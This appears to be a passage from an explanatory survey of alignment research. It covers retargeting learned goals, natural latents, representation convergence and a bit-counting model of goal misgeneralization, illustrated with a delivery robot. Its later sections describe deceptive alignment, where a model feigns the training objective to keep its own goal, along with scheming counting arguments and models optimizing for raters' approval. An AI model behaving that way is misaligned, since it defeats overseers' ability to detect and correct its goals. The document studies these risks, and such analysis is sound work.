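*Searching for Goals* tries retargeting in a richer game, Craftax, which resembles a two-dimensional Minecraft with monsters. The agent earns reward for many achievements, such as gathering resources and making tools, and this variety might encourage it to learn a search that can serve many goals. The agent has about 5 million parameters and trained for a billion steps on reward alone.

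The first attempt looked for goals in the network's activity using linear probes, which are simple functions trained to read a property from a network. The probes accurately predicted which of several likely goals the agent was pursuing, but so did baseline probes that saw only the game observation. The network's activity therefore fails Li and colleagues' test for a learned representation, which requires that an equally simple function can't read the same property directly from the input. This is only weak evidence against a goal component, because what the agent should do next in Craftax is often obvious from the screen and the inventory, so a real goal representation would have had little room to beat the baseline. In the steering test, which is more informative, adding the directions that the probes had learned to the network's activity didn't make the agent pursue other goals.

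The second attempt changed the weights:

1. Train a copy of the agent for another 50 million steps on a new reward, such as one that counts only killing cows, while penalizing changes to the weights.
2. Rank the weights by how much they changed.
3. Copy only the most-changed weights into the original agent, and measure its reward over 1,000 episodes.

Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the network, was enough to make the original agent do as well on the new reward as the retrained copy. In the examples, the modified agent made torches, built bridges across water or hunted cows.

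This is weaker evidence of a goal slot than it first appears, because the weights came from an agent that had already trained on the new goal, so the method saved no training. That training took 50 million steps, a twentieth of the original training, so the change required a lot of feedback even though it affected few parameters. The change also contains far more information than the name of a goal. Just specifying which 500 of 5 million weights to change takes about 7,400 bits, whereas picking one goal from a list of a thousand takes 10.

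*Searching for Goals* also found that each goal had its own set of weights, with no common set that could take an arbitrary goal. It interprets this to mean that the agent has reflexes, such as "gather coal when coal is near", and that the transplant strengthens one of them. The agent showed no sign of long-range planning that could be redirected to another goal. Every reward was for something useful in ordinary play, so the experiment does not show whether the method could produce a goal for which the agent had no reflexes.

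### Language models

The transplant method came from research on language models. According to *Searching for Goals*, Panigrahi and others found in 2023 that copying a sparse set of weights from a fine-tuned language model into its base model recovers much of the benefit of fine-tuning. That experiment transferred skills at particular tasks rather than changing what an agent aims at across all its tasks.

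Language models may be better suited to retargeting than the Craftax agent in one respect. They learn from vast amounts of text, so they may already have something like a goal for almost anything an engineer would choose, which might make the lack of a common slot matter less.

They are also easy to retarget in an everyday sense, since a user can ask for a poem and then for a tax calculation. Wentworth's outermost call would be whatever determines whether the model does what the prompt asks, and changing the prompt doesn't change it. Some models do better when they reason for longer, but this isn't good evidence of a retargetable search either. The longer reasoning could be a learned sequence of useful habits, with no explicit goal that an engineer could replace.

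### Planners that take the goal as an input

All these difficulties come from looking for a goal inside a network that nobody designed to have one. Developers can instead write the search by hand and give it the goal as an input. In V-JEPA 2, for example, retargeting the search means supplying a different goal image.

Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Aim Short to Reach Far*, studied what the choice of target does in planners like this. They used versions of LeWorldModel, one of the models in the AnyGoal tests, and kept all its weights frozen. If z is the representation of the current image, F(z, u) is the predicted representation after a block of five actions u, and q is the target, the planner chooses the block that minimizes

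‖F(z, u) − q‖².

Normally, q is the representation of the final goal. Liu and colleagues proved that planning towards the final goal can fail even when the predictions are perfect and the planner always finds the best block. Their example is an agent that can only move forwards along the curve (s, s²), from s = −1.5 to a goal at s = 2, with each block advancing it by at most 0.625. Its squared distance to the goal is 15.3 at the start and 18.7 after a full block, because the curve first dips away from the goal. The planner picks the smaller distance, so the agent never moves. If it is given six closely spaced points along the curve as successive targets, the agent reaches the goal.

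The method finds intermediate targets in the recordings used to train the world model. It looks for a recorded stretch that begins like the current image and ends like the goal, then uses the image five steps in as the target. The experiments compared this with aiming at the final goal and with using a small network trained to predict a good intermediate target. The goals were 100 to 150 actions away, and each task had 128 trials.

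| Task | Final goal as target | Learned intermediate target | Recorded intermediate target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 7.0% | 62.5% | 46.9% |
| Push-T | 2.3% | 52.3% | 69.5% |
| Reacher | 25.8% | 54.7% | 75.8% |
| TwoRoom | 1.6% | 53.1% | 46.9% |
| Mean | 9.2% | 55.7% | 59.8% |

More search didn't make up for a poor target. The planner improves its plan in rounds, and two rounds with an intermediate target beat 30 rounds with the final goal on every task. On Push-T, in all 89 successful runs with recorded targets, the agent got further from success before getting closer. Of the 125 runs that failed with the final goal as the target, 100 ended with the agent hardly moving.

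The intermediate targets were steps towards the same final goal, so this didn't test giving an agent a different goal. But it suggests a problem with the third operation in Wentworth's list. Even if a planner has a perfectly separate goal input, putting the right goal there may produce an agent that does nothing. The planner also needs a way to break the goal into parts it can reach, as a general-purpose search does when it sets subgoals. This system could do that because it had the recordings and was told how many actions away the goal was. If the delivery robot's recordings contained no trip to the west door, the planner would find no useful step towards it in them.

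Hand-written search doesn't entirely remove learned goals from the system either. *Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022), a project that Wentworth supervised, proposed combining a world model trained only on prediction with a hard-coded search. A program would derive the goal from the world model by finding the human operator in it and inferring what the operator values, favouring simple goals that the operator pursues much better than a random policy would. To make the search fast enough, the design also includes learned heuristics that predict its results. According to the proposal, these heuristics could become mesa-optimizers with goals of their own. One contributor initially thought that inner misalignment was a side issue for agents of this kind, but by the end of the project thought it was the main problem.

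## Checking whether the intended goal is a concept in the world model

Retargeting an agent's search requires finding the intended goal among its concepts, so it works only if the goal is one of them. Selecting a goal with a small amount of reward has the same requirement. About 10 bits are enough to pick "parcel" from 1,000 concepts, but only if the delivery robot's world model has that concept. If the model represents parcels, empty boxes and bins alike as brown things on the floor, training on rewards would have to create the concept as well as select it.

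A robot that predicts warehouse video well probably has a concept of a parcel. It is much less obvious that a predictive system has a usable concept of what a user intends or of human values.

### Why good prediction isn't enough

*Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) considers a computer that simulates every molecule in a group of people. It could predict everything they do, including what they do because of their values, so in one sense it contains those values. But an engineer who wanted to use the values as a goal would still have to specify which patterns of molecules make them up, and the simulation wouldn't help with that.

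The same is true of a simulated forest, which has no variable for "tree". Yet neural networks trained to predict often represent trees simply, for example with one neuron or one direction in the activity of a few neurons. Wentworth attributes this to the networks' limited capacity. The exact positions of a tree's molecules have effects, but noise wipes out those effects before they reach anything far away. A network can't track every molecule as a perfect simulation can, so it does better by keeping a summary of what matters at a distance. If that summary stays much the same whatever distance we choose, it is a natural abstraction.

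Wentworth expects human values to be part of the concept "human" in roughly the way that a branching pattern is part of the concept "tree". Values are messy, because evolution assembled them from whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, but he argues that this doesn't rule them out as a concept, since trees are messy inside too. He gave a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would end up with a simple representation of human values. He gave only about 10% for the whole path to an aligned AI, because training would also have to select that representation.

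Wentworth later distinguished values from the things people value, such as liberty. He said that his 70% had been for the things people value, and that his estimate for those would now be 85% or more. He was less sure about values themselves, partly because they differ so much between cultures. The original post speaks of "human values", so the 70% could be misread if quoted without saying which claim it is for. The robot could have good concepts of speed and of unbroken crockery without any concept of how a particular customer would trade one against the other.

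### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give a formal version of the idea. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, use different latents, Λ_A and Λ_B, but make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂:

P(X₁, X₂ | Alice's model) = P(X₁, X₂ | Bob's model).

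Each agent's latent must satisfy *mediation*, which means that it fully explains the connection between the two parts:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).

Once we know Λ, learning X₁ doesn't help us predict X₂. The other condition is *redundancy*, which means that either part is enough to work out the latent:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. We get nearly the same temperature from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once we know it, we learn almost nothing about the details of one chunk by studying a distant one.

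The theorem is that if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any mediating latent Bob uses. Everything X₁ and X₂ have in common must pass through Bob's latent, Λ_B. That includes Alice's latent, since she could work it out from either part, so Λ_B must determine it.

Redundancy is also necessary for this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. Alice's latent is then a function of Bob's only if X₁ determines it. Bob could also use X₂, so X₂ must determine Alice's latent too.

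The guarantee survives small errors in the two conditions. Let ε_med measure how far Bob's latent is from perfect mediation, and let ε_red be the uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains after seeing either part. Then

H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red,

where the left side is the uncertainty about Alice's latent, in bits, for someone who knows Bob's.

### A coin with an unknown bias

Two sets of 500 flips of a coin with unknown bias are independent given the bias, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly. Either set also gives a good estimate of the bias, with a standard error of at most √(0.25/500), or about 0.02.

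By contrast, a variable that records whether an odd number of the first three flips came up heads fails both redundancy and mediation. Redundancy fails because the first half of the flips determines the variable, but the second half is almost no help in predicting it if the coin is close to fair. Mediation fails because knowing the variable still leaves the bias unknown, so the two halves remain correlated through the bias. Two good predictors of coin flips would both need something like the bias but not this variable.

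Strictly speaking, the exact bias isn't redundant either, since no finite number of flips determines it, so it has to be rounded. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, there are two batches of 1,000 flips, and the question is only whether the first batch has more heads or tails. Someone who sees the second batch is left with 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this on average, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. By the theorem, the bias then determines the answer to within about 0.12 bits.

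Rounding, however, loses information. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the two halves of 500 flips share about 3.4 bits of information, and knowing which side the coin favours accounts for at most 1 bit of that. Dividing the possible biases into ten equal ranges reduces the mediation error to about 0.6 bits, but the redundancy error is then about 0.4 bits. Even in this simple case, a concept is natural only to a degree, and someone has to decide how much error is acceptable.

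### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't rule out the molecular simulation. Bob can use all of X₁ as his latent, and Alice's concept is then a function of it, but possibly a hopelessly complicated one. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a review of Wentworth's programme, makes this point with an example from cryptography. Some scrambling functions preserve all the information in a message, yet nobody could feasibly recover the message from the result. An engineer needs a concept that a simple function can extract from the latent, and information theory alone doesn't provide that. Wentworth and Lorell do argue that a predictor with limited bandwidth will tend to represent natural latents, because these are the smallest variables that mediate. This repeats the 2020 argument, and they present it as an intuition rather than a theorem.

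The result also depends on how we divide the world into parts. Chan and colleagues imagine two particles whose positions are always either both positive or both negative. The sign is redundant information because either particle's position reveals it. If we instead describe the system by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, the redundancy disappears because the distance doesn't reveal the sign, although nothing physical has changed. The robot's engineers could reasonably divide their footage by camera or by hour, but the natural parts of a conversation are much harder to identify.

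There may also be too many natural latents. Adragna, a commenter on LessWrong, pointed out that a collection of dogs contains many smaller collections, such as the grey dogs with three legs, each with its own shared properties. Ten dogs can form more than 1,000 groups. One answer is that some latents are natural over much larger parts of the world than others, and "dog" is more widely useful than "grey dog with three legs". That seems right for dogs, but it favours broad concepts, and a developer may want a narrow one.

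Chan and colleagues think abstractions are worth studying for alignment, but they warn against treating the theorems as evidence for the main empirical claims. When they wrote, no theorem showed that real learning systems would converge on the same abstractions, or that natural abstractions form a discrete set rather than blending into one another. There had also been no major experimental test, almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to run one. Wentworth largely accepted the criticism about missing theory and said he had been overexcited in one of his claims. The 2025 theorem states the conditions for translation precisely, but it still assumes that both agents have latents that mediate.

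### From trees to intentions

The two conditions can help us judge whether "what the user intends" resembles "tree". Suppose a customer asks the delivery robot for the blue parcel and later reacts to whatever it brings. Let X₁ be the request and X₂ the reaction. Either one will usually reveal which parcel the customer wanted, so that part of the intention largely satisfies the redundancy condition. But the customer may also prefer to wait an hour rather than receive a dented box, and this preference shows only in the reaction. By the definition, it isn't natural over these two observations, although it could easily be the part of the intention that the robot gets wrong.

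Mediation is also a problem because intention isn't the only thing that connects a customer's request to their reaction. An impatient customer may make a curt request and react angrily, whichever parcel they wanted. A variable that fully explains the connection therefore has to include impatience as well as intention, and a predictor might store the two as a single variable.

More observations would help. With a hundred deliveries to the same customer, either half of the deliveries would probably reveal the customer's attitude to dents, just as 500 flips reveal a coin's bias. So a person's stable preferences are better candidates for natural latents than what they want on one occasion, especially an unusual one.

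It is also unclear what makes one user's intention the same kind of thing as another's. Wentworth and Lorell raise this puzzle about colour in *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* (2024), asking what makes the redness of a marker the same as the redness of a car. They prove that a sufficiently robust natural latent over a mixture of situations is also natural over each situation in the mixture, but leave the connection between this theorem and the puzzle for later work. For intentions, the theorem suggests looking for one variable that works across many users and tasks, rather than a separate one for each.

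### Neighbouring concepts

A system that predicts people well will have many concepts close to the intended one. These might include what the customer asked for, what they would say they wanted, and what would earn a good rating. In most deliveries, these all match what the customer intended.

The same is true of values. A good predictor of human behaviour needs a concept of what people say they value, and probably several, because different groups say different things. If developers collect feedback by asking people, those concepts may fit the feedback better than values themselves do. Wentworth agreed with this objection and gave it as his main reason for expecting alignment by default to fail even if natural abstractions exist. Which concept the feedback selects is a separate question from which ones the model has. But having several similar concepts already makes the model harder to inspect,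 because a feature that is active whenever customers get what they intended could represent any of them.

### Concepts that are too vague to optimize

The pointer resolution problem occurs when a model has the right concept but in too little detail to serve as a goal. A network trained on prediction learns each concept only as precisely as its predictions require. The robot's concept of an intact parcel might be only a box with straight edges, which is enough to predict video of a warehouse. If the robot searched for plans that satisfy this concept, a plan that kept the box straight but broke every glass inside would also count as a success.

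Such a concept might work at first but fail as the system learns more. Once the robot learns that boxes have contents, its old concept of "intact" could mean either an undamaged box or undamaged contents, and whoever set the goal never chose between them. People have the same problem with outdated concepts. If someone from the eighteenth century were deciding whether to eat meat and asked us whether animals have souls, we would have to work out whether to answer about consciousness, moral status or something else.

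Retargeting a search doesn't add detail to the model's concept of the goal. One proposed remedy is to supply information about the goal throughout training, so that the concept becomes more precise as the system becomes more capable. But then the developers need a precise specification themselves, and much of the appeal of pointing at a concept the model already had was that it avoided this.

### Agreement that stops at the edge of the data

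Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions, but real systems' predictions match only approximately. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell showed how much this can matter, using a hypothetical channel that takes in and puts out a million bits. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, while the other is almost certain that it is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's theory a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰.

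The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two agents is only about 50 bits, which is tiny compared with a million. But the whole message is a natural latent for the first agent, while the second agent's natural latent is empty. Wentworth and Lorell later found one way to construct latents that limits the disagreement, but the limit loosens as the number of observed parts grows, and they call it mediocre.

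Some commenters doubted that systems trained on similar data would ever differ like this, and they may be right about ordinary cases. The two agents disagree completely about what the channel does, so a measure that rates them as close fails to capture that disagreement. The worry for a goal is a milder version of this problem. A developer and a model might agree about every delivery so far and still disagree about a kind of delivery that neither has seen. For example, if the robot could talk a customer into being happy with a broken vase, the old footage wouldn't settle whether the customer had got what they intended.

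### Do trained networks share concepts?

Researchers can also compare trained networks directly. In 2024, Huh and others proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one model learns from text and another from images. Wentworth and Lorell cite this work as evidence that concepts converge.

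Earlier evidence was mixed. The review by Chan and colleagues mentions that the game-playing system AlphaZero learned human chess concepts, and that different image networks often learn similar features. But separate training runs of the language model BERT generalized differently, and small networks trained on the same algebra task learned different representations even with the same design and the same data order.

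Researchers compare two networks by giving both the same items and checking whether the networks organize the items in the same way. Global measures, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), compare the overall pattern of similarities between items. Local measures, such as mutual nearest neighbours, count how many of each item's closest neighbours the two networks share.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that the size of the networks had inflated the evidence. Networks with wider layers get higher CKA scores by chance. Deeper networks also have an advantage, because researchers usually report the best match between any two layers. Two networks with 30 layers each offer 900 pairs to choose from. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the items in one network, so that any remaining similarity was accidental.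 If τ is a score that chance rarely exceeds, and the maximum is 1, the corrected score is

s_cal = max((s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0).

A raw score of 0.5 therefore falls to about 0.17 if chance alone often produces scores up to 0.4.

The correction was applied to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with matching text. The correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA score fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation between capability and the mutual nearest neighbours score stayed near 0.85. More capable language models matched the vision models more closely on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were.

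Shared neighbours suggest that different models group parcels together, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to find a concept. They are less help in optimizing it, because a planner that picks the action whose predicted result is closest to the goal relies on distances, which the models don't share. Two models could agree on which scenes contain parcels and still rank a robot's plans differently.

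Even the agreement on neighbours may be coarse. Earlier tests used about 1,000 items. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports that with millions of items, agreement fell substantially and what remained reflected broad categories. This is probably because in a small collection, the nearest neighbours of a photograph of a dog are the other dogs, while in a huge one, two models' neighbours match only if the models represent breed, pose and background similarly. The difference between what users intend and what they say is also subtle, so tests on small collections probably can't show whether models share it. Researchers have also found that language models agree more about common words than about rare ones.

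Part of the dispute is over what should count as convergence. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that global and local measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) arrange the competing criteria in a single mathematical structure and argue that studies reached different conclusions because they used different criteria. They also find that the training procedure and objective determine which criteria separately trained models reliably meet. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that researchers still disagree about what the representations are supposed to converge to.

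*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and concludes that they share a representation of their inputs but reason differently. It compares them to mammals, whose early visual systems are alike while their systems for planning and decisions differ between species. Untrained models in the study scored higher on CKA, a measure of how similar representations are, than trained ones (0.864 versus 0.612). Network width inflates CKA, so these figures may reflect the measure more than the effects of learning, but they show that two models can score high without having learned the same concepts.

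*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a more basic objection, which philosophers call the disjunction problem. The frog in Fodor's example might represent flies, black dots, or "fly or dot", and comparing two frogs with identical brains wouldn't show which. Similarly, two networks could converge on a concept that covers "what the user intends or says", and their agreement wouldn't show whether the concept was about what the user intends or what the user says.

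Most of this research is on models of text and images. A planning agent would use a model that predicts the effects of actions, and *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes the extension to such models as largely unexplored. The evidence makes it quite likely that a good predictor has everyday concepts such as "parcel", but it gives much less support to the hope that the predictor represents intentions separately from everything that usually accompanies them.

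### How to check a given model

The most important test cases are those where neighbouring concepts disagree. Suppose the engineers test their robot on 1,000 recorded deliveries, and in 980 of them the customer meant what they said. A probe trained to read "what the customer intended" from the network's activity could score 98% by reading what the customer said. A probe that did this would be wrong on every one of 200 deliveries in which customers misspoke, such as by giving the wrong parcel number. The engineers should include some of these cases in the probe's training data and use new kinds of disagreement in the final test, such as sarcasm or a request copied from somebody else's order. The probe should also beat an equally simple function of the raw input, as in Li and colleagues' test for a world model.

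A feature that seems to match the intended concept may also miss some examples of it. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studied sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's activity into features that people can interpret. It found that features that seemed to stand for a single concept failed to activate in some cases where they should have. A robot's "parcel" feature might similarly stay off for cardboard tubes because a separate "tube" feature covers them, and a robot that used the "parcel" feature as its goal would leave the tubes behind. The engineers should therefore test unusual examples of the concept as well as typical ones.

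Next, the engineers should edit the model's representations, because a probe can read information that the network never uses. If they change the intended parcel from blue to red and leave the request alone, the model should predict that the customer will be annoyed to receive the blue one. Its prediction of the written order, which records the customer's words, should stay the same. Editing the representation of what the customer said should change the predicted order but not the predicted reaction to the parcel. If both edits change both predictions, the model probably doesn't represent the two concepts separately, or the engineers haven't found where it does.

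Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, draw a related distinction between an explanation that gives the same outputs as a network and one that also matches its internal steps. They argue that finding the second kind depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalize. If the conjecture is false, a model could have the intended concept in a form that nobody would recognize. Wentworth had a similar worry in 2020, because nobody knew what kind of mathematical object to look for when trying to find values. Failing to find the intended concept is therefore weaker evidence than finding it.

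To find out whether the concept is too vague, the engineers can optimize for it in simulation. They use the concept to score plans, pick the best of 10, then of 1,000, then of 100,000, and ask people to rate each winner without seeing its score. If people's ratings keep improving, the concept is precise enough for a search of that size. If the ratings improve at first and then fall while the scores keep rising, the search has started to find plans that fit the model's concept but not what people meant by it, such as the undented box full of broken glass.

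## Estimating what a small goal signal leaves undecided

Suppose the delivery robot's world model does have a clear concept of a parcel. It also has a concept of the east door, and the twenty rewarded trips are consistent with either as the goal. Which one the robot learns depends on what training favours before any rewards arrive, and on how much the rewards change that. A rich world model affects both, which is why some people expect it to make goal misgeneralization rarer and others expect the opposite.

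### Weighing goals in bits

One way to make the disagreement precise is to treat training as a choice among goals. Each goal g starts with a weight that halves for every extra bit it takes to name the goal, given the world model M:

prior weight of g = 2^(−K(g|M)),

where K(g|M) is the number of bits. Feedback then multiplies each goal's weight by the probability of the observed labels if that goal were the right one. Suppose a proxy takes L fewer bits to name than the intended goal. After feedback, the intended goal's lead over the proxy, in bits, is

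−L + Σ_i log₂ [P(label i | intended) / P(label i | proxy)].

A lead of 1 bit means odds of 2 to 1, and a lead of 10 bits means odds of about 1,000 to 1.

The bit counts and error rates below are invented for illustration. Nobody knows how to count the bits for a goal in a real network. The calculation is useful because it shows what each side has to assume.

A reviewer of *Alignment By Default* described a similar setting, in which an AI predicts a long stream of observations and only occasionally receives a label. If the labels are complicated to describe from scratch but simple to describe in terms of what the AI already predicts, the observations reduce the number of labels it needs. The reviewer was confident that someone could make this rigorous, but added that the AI would always need some labels.

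### One distinguishing episode instead of twelve

Without a world model, "go to the east door" might take 50 bits, because the robot only has to keep driving in one direction until it sees a door frame. "Fetch the parcel" might take 80, because the robot has to recognize a parcel from any angle and in any light. The proxy then takes 30 fewer bits.

With the world model, the robot already represents both goals. Suppose the east door appears twice as often in the footage as the parcel. An efficient code gives more common things shorter names, so if "parcel" takes 11 bits, "east door" takes 10, and the proxy's description is now 1 bit shorter.

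The engineers then run some episodes with the parcel at the west door, and a random 10% of the labels in these episodes are wrong. A correct label in one of these distinguishing episodes is nine times as probable under the intended goal as under the proxy, so it gives log₂ 9, or 3.17, bits of evidence for the intended goal. A wrong label gives the same amount of evidence for the proxy. On average, an episode gives 0.9 × 3.17 − 0.1 × 3.17, or about 2.5, bits of evidence for the intended goal.

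Without the world model, it takes about 12 distinguishing episodes to cancel the door's 30-bit lead. Even then, wrong labels leave the door ahead about a third of the time, and reducing that to 3% takes 18 episodes. With the world model, one episode is usually enough. Its label has a 90% chance of being correct, and a correct label moves the odds from 2 to 1 against the parcel to 4.5 to 1 in its favour. If the parcel is somewhere other than the east door in only one episode out of 100, training takes about 1,200 episodes without the world model and about 100 with it.

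People learn from a few examples in the same way. In a reply to *Alignment By Default*, Byrnes imagines someone who doesn't share our language pointing at two power outlets, one after the other. We would assume they meant power outlets, even though "places not to touch with a screwdriver" fits just as well. He is much less hopeful about human values. If the goal is whatever an ideal philosopher would endorse after very long reflection, he says he wouldn't recognize the concept even after ten examples.

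### When the proxies are cheap too

If the parcel is at the east door in every episode, the labels fit both goals equally well, so the sum in the formula is zero. More training then doesn't change the door's 1-bit lead, and the odds are still 2 to 1 against the parcel after two million trips.

The door won't be the only proxy that can be specified in a few bits using the world model. Suppose 15 concepts fit all the rewards as well as "parcel" does, including the mat in front of the door, the lamp above it and "brown box", and each takes 10 bits. Each has twice the weight of "parcel", so together they have 30 times its weight, and the intended goal has a probability of 1 in 31, or about 3%. An episode with the parcel at the west door counts against the mat and the lamp as well as the door, but not against "brown box". To distinguish "brown box" from "parcel", the engineers have to think of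 trying a parcel that isn't brown or a brown box that isn't a parcel.

Still, 3% is far better than the robot's chance of getting the intended goal without a world model, when a single proxy's description was 30 bits shorter and the odds against the intended goal were about a billion to one. Proxies with short descriptions therefore don't by themselves show that a rich world model makes the wrong goal more likely. In this calculation, it does so only if it shortens some proxy's description by more than the intended goal's. The most worrying candidate is "whatever the raters approve". A robot with no model of people would need a huge description of a rater to pursue that goal, but a robot that predicts people well could specify it in a few dozen bits.

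A world model can also make the outcome worse without changing which goal the agent is likely to end up with. As Ngo and colleagues feared, it makes the agent better at pursuing that goal, whatever it is.

### How real training may depart from this

Carlsmith complains that discussions of simplicity are often vague about which kind they mean and in what sense training selects for it. Hubinger, for example, uses the length of the code needed to write down the network's algorithm. Belrose and Pope point out in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that if "simple" means short in an efficient code, and an efficient code gives short names to likely things, then the claim that training favours simple goals is true by definition. The robot's numbers have a related weakness, because the door got a shorter name for appearing more often in the video, and nobody has shown that training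 on reward favours goals whose objects a camera saw more often.

Also, real training adjusts the network's weights in small steps from their current values rather than comparing a list of goals. If the robot happens to learn "east door" first and earns full reward on every trip, little pushes it towards parcels, even if "parcel" would have been the shorter description.

The episode counts also assume that the learner uses all the information in each label. Suppose the parcel is at the west door and the robot drives east. The reward of zero is evidence against "east door", but many reinforcement learning methods learn little from it unless the robot sometimes wanders west and finds the parcel. Such methods could easily need thousands of episodes instead of twelve.

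Finally, training may not produce a single goal. The maze-solving network that Mini and colleagues studied pursued both the cheese and the top-right corner, depending on the maze. For a network like that, the odds might describe how often it pursues each goal rather than the probability that it has one goal or the other.

### The feedback window

So far, the only errors in the feedback have been random, but people who rate an AI's behaviour also make predictable mistakes. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth assumes that any data about what people want is at best a proxy for it. He hopes a pretrained system will use its concept of human values anyway, because that is the easiest way for it to predict the data fairly well.

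This can work only if the feedback is good enough to pick out the intended concept but too poor or too scarce to teach the system exactly what mistakes its raters make. Wentworth wrote that the window between these limits "may not even exist".

We can work out when it would exist for the robot. Suppose the raters trust the robot's own reports, and in 5% of episodes they approve a delivery that went to the wrong desk. They make no other mistakes. The goal "what raters approve" then predicts every label. The intended goal can explain the 5% only as random errors, which costs it

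−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits

per episode on average. If "what raters approve" takes 20 more bits to name than the intended goal, it catches up after about 70 episodes. From then on, more feedback of the same kind only adds to its lead.

The window opens when the intended goal overtakes the east-door goal. If the east-door goal starts 1 bit ahead, as before, and the parcel is away from the east door in 2% of episodes, this takes about 13 episodes on average. The table also shows the cases where a random 10% of the labels are flipped and where the raters' approval is much easier to name.

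| Raters' errors | Extra bits to name "what raters approve" | Intended goal passes the east door | Raters' approval passes the intended goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% systematic | 20 | after 13 episodes | after 70 episodes |
| 5% systematic, 10% random | 20 | after 27 episodes | after 174 episodes |
| 5% systematic | 3 | after 13 episodes | after 10 episodes |

Random errors make the window wider because they hide the pattern in the systematic ones. This fits Wentworth's counterintuitive suggestion that very noisy data might help. The last row has no window, because the raters' approval overtakes the intended goal before the intended goal can pass the door. A better model of people could have this effect by making the raters' habits easier to name. The same pretraining may supply the knowledge that makes both "parcel" and "what raters approve" easy to name.

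Wentworth gave this step a 10–20% chance of success, assuming that the system has a simple representation of human values. Multiplying by his 70% for that assumption gives 7–14%, and he put the whole path at about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. He expected most of the objectives people train on to fail, because even a little data would distinguish them from human values. His estimate relies on developers trying many objectives and keeping the AIs that seem to do what people want. But this is another way of selecting for approval. Wentworth thought the most likely failure was a system optimized to look as if it was working, whether or not it was trying to deceive anyone.

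Byrnes thought 10% was much too high. He argued that a model trained on text would certainly learn what people mean by "human values", but that meaning is messy and contradictory. An AI that maximized human values as the average YouTube video uses the term would probably produce a lot of showy virtue and do very little good. If the approach did work, he expected it would be because people had learned by trial and error which concepts to use as goals and how to notice when those concepts break down in new situations.

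### Knowing the intended goal without holding it

An episode can distinguish the two goals only if they lead to different behaviour in it, and under deceptive alignment they may not. *Deceptive Alignment*, part of Hubinger and colleagues' work on learned optimization, argues that a mesa-optimizer has a reason to act as if it had the training objective when its own objective extends beyond the next parameter update, because an update might replace that objective.

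A deceptively aligned robot that wanted to visit the east door as often as possible over the next year would still fetch parcels from the west door during training. It would get the same labels as a robot that wants parcels, so each episode provides log₂ 1 = 0 bits for telling the two apart. This holds for twelve distinguishing episodes or twelve thousand, as long as the robot recognizes them as training.

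In the discussion under *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth offered natural abstractions as a reason to worry less about inner misalignment. He reasoned that if many different kinds of predictive systems learn an accurate concept of what the engineers want, a trained system is less likely to end up with a crude approximation as its goal. Another commenter replied that this makes proxy goals less likely but not deceptive alignment, because a deceptive system also has the accurate concept, in its world model rather than its objective. In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger argues that deceptive alignment is the default outcome and says it accounts for most of the existential risk from AI.

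The reviewer of *Alignment By Default* raised a stranger version of the problem, in which the AI misunderstands its user. The AI might consider the hypothesis that the user has completely alien values and has been pretending to be an ordinary human. This hypothesis could predict everything the AI ever observes as well as the ordinary explanation does, so no amount of feedback would count against it. Wentworth thought there were good arguments that such hypotheses wouldn't cause much trouble.

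When feedback can't distinguish between goals, the odds between them depend only on their prior weights. Suppose 1,000 different long-term goals would each give a capable robot a reason to act as its engineers want, and each takes 10 bits to specify. Their combined weight is about 1, compared with 2⁻¹¹ for the parcel goal. If working out how to deceive the engineers takes d further bits, a number nobody has a good way to estimate, the odds in favour of deception are about 2^(11−d) to 1. That is 64 to 1 in favour at d = 5 and 16 to 1 against at d = 15.

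Byrnes argued in the discussion under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that, for a powerful AI, much of what deception requires shouldn't count against it. A randomly initialized network can't carry out a long deception, but asking about a system that already plans far ahead and understands people assumes that training gave it those abilities. He accepted that deception also takes more computation while the system is running, since it has to keep track of both the truth and its cover story. This is evidence against deception, though he thought it might be extremely weak.

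### Counting goals

That last calculation depended heavily on the number of possible goals. Arguments that rely on this number are called counting arguments. Carlsmith describes one as follows. A system that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal and earn high reward by playing along. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

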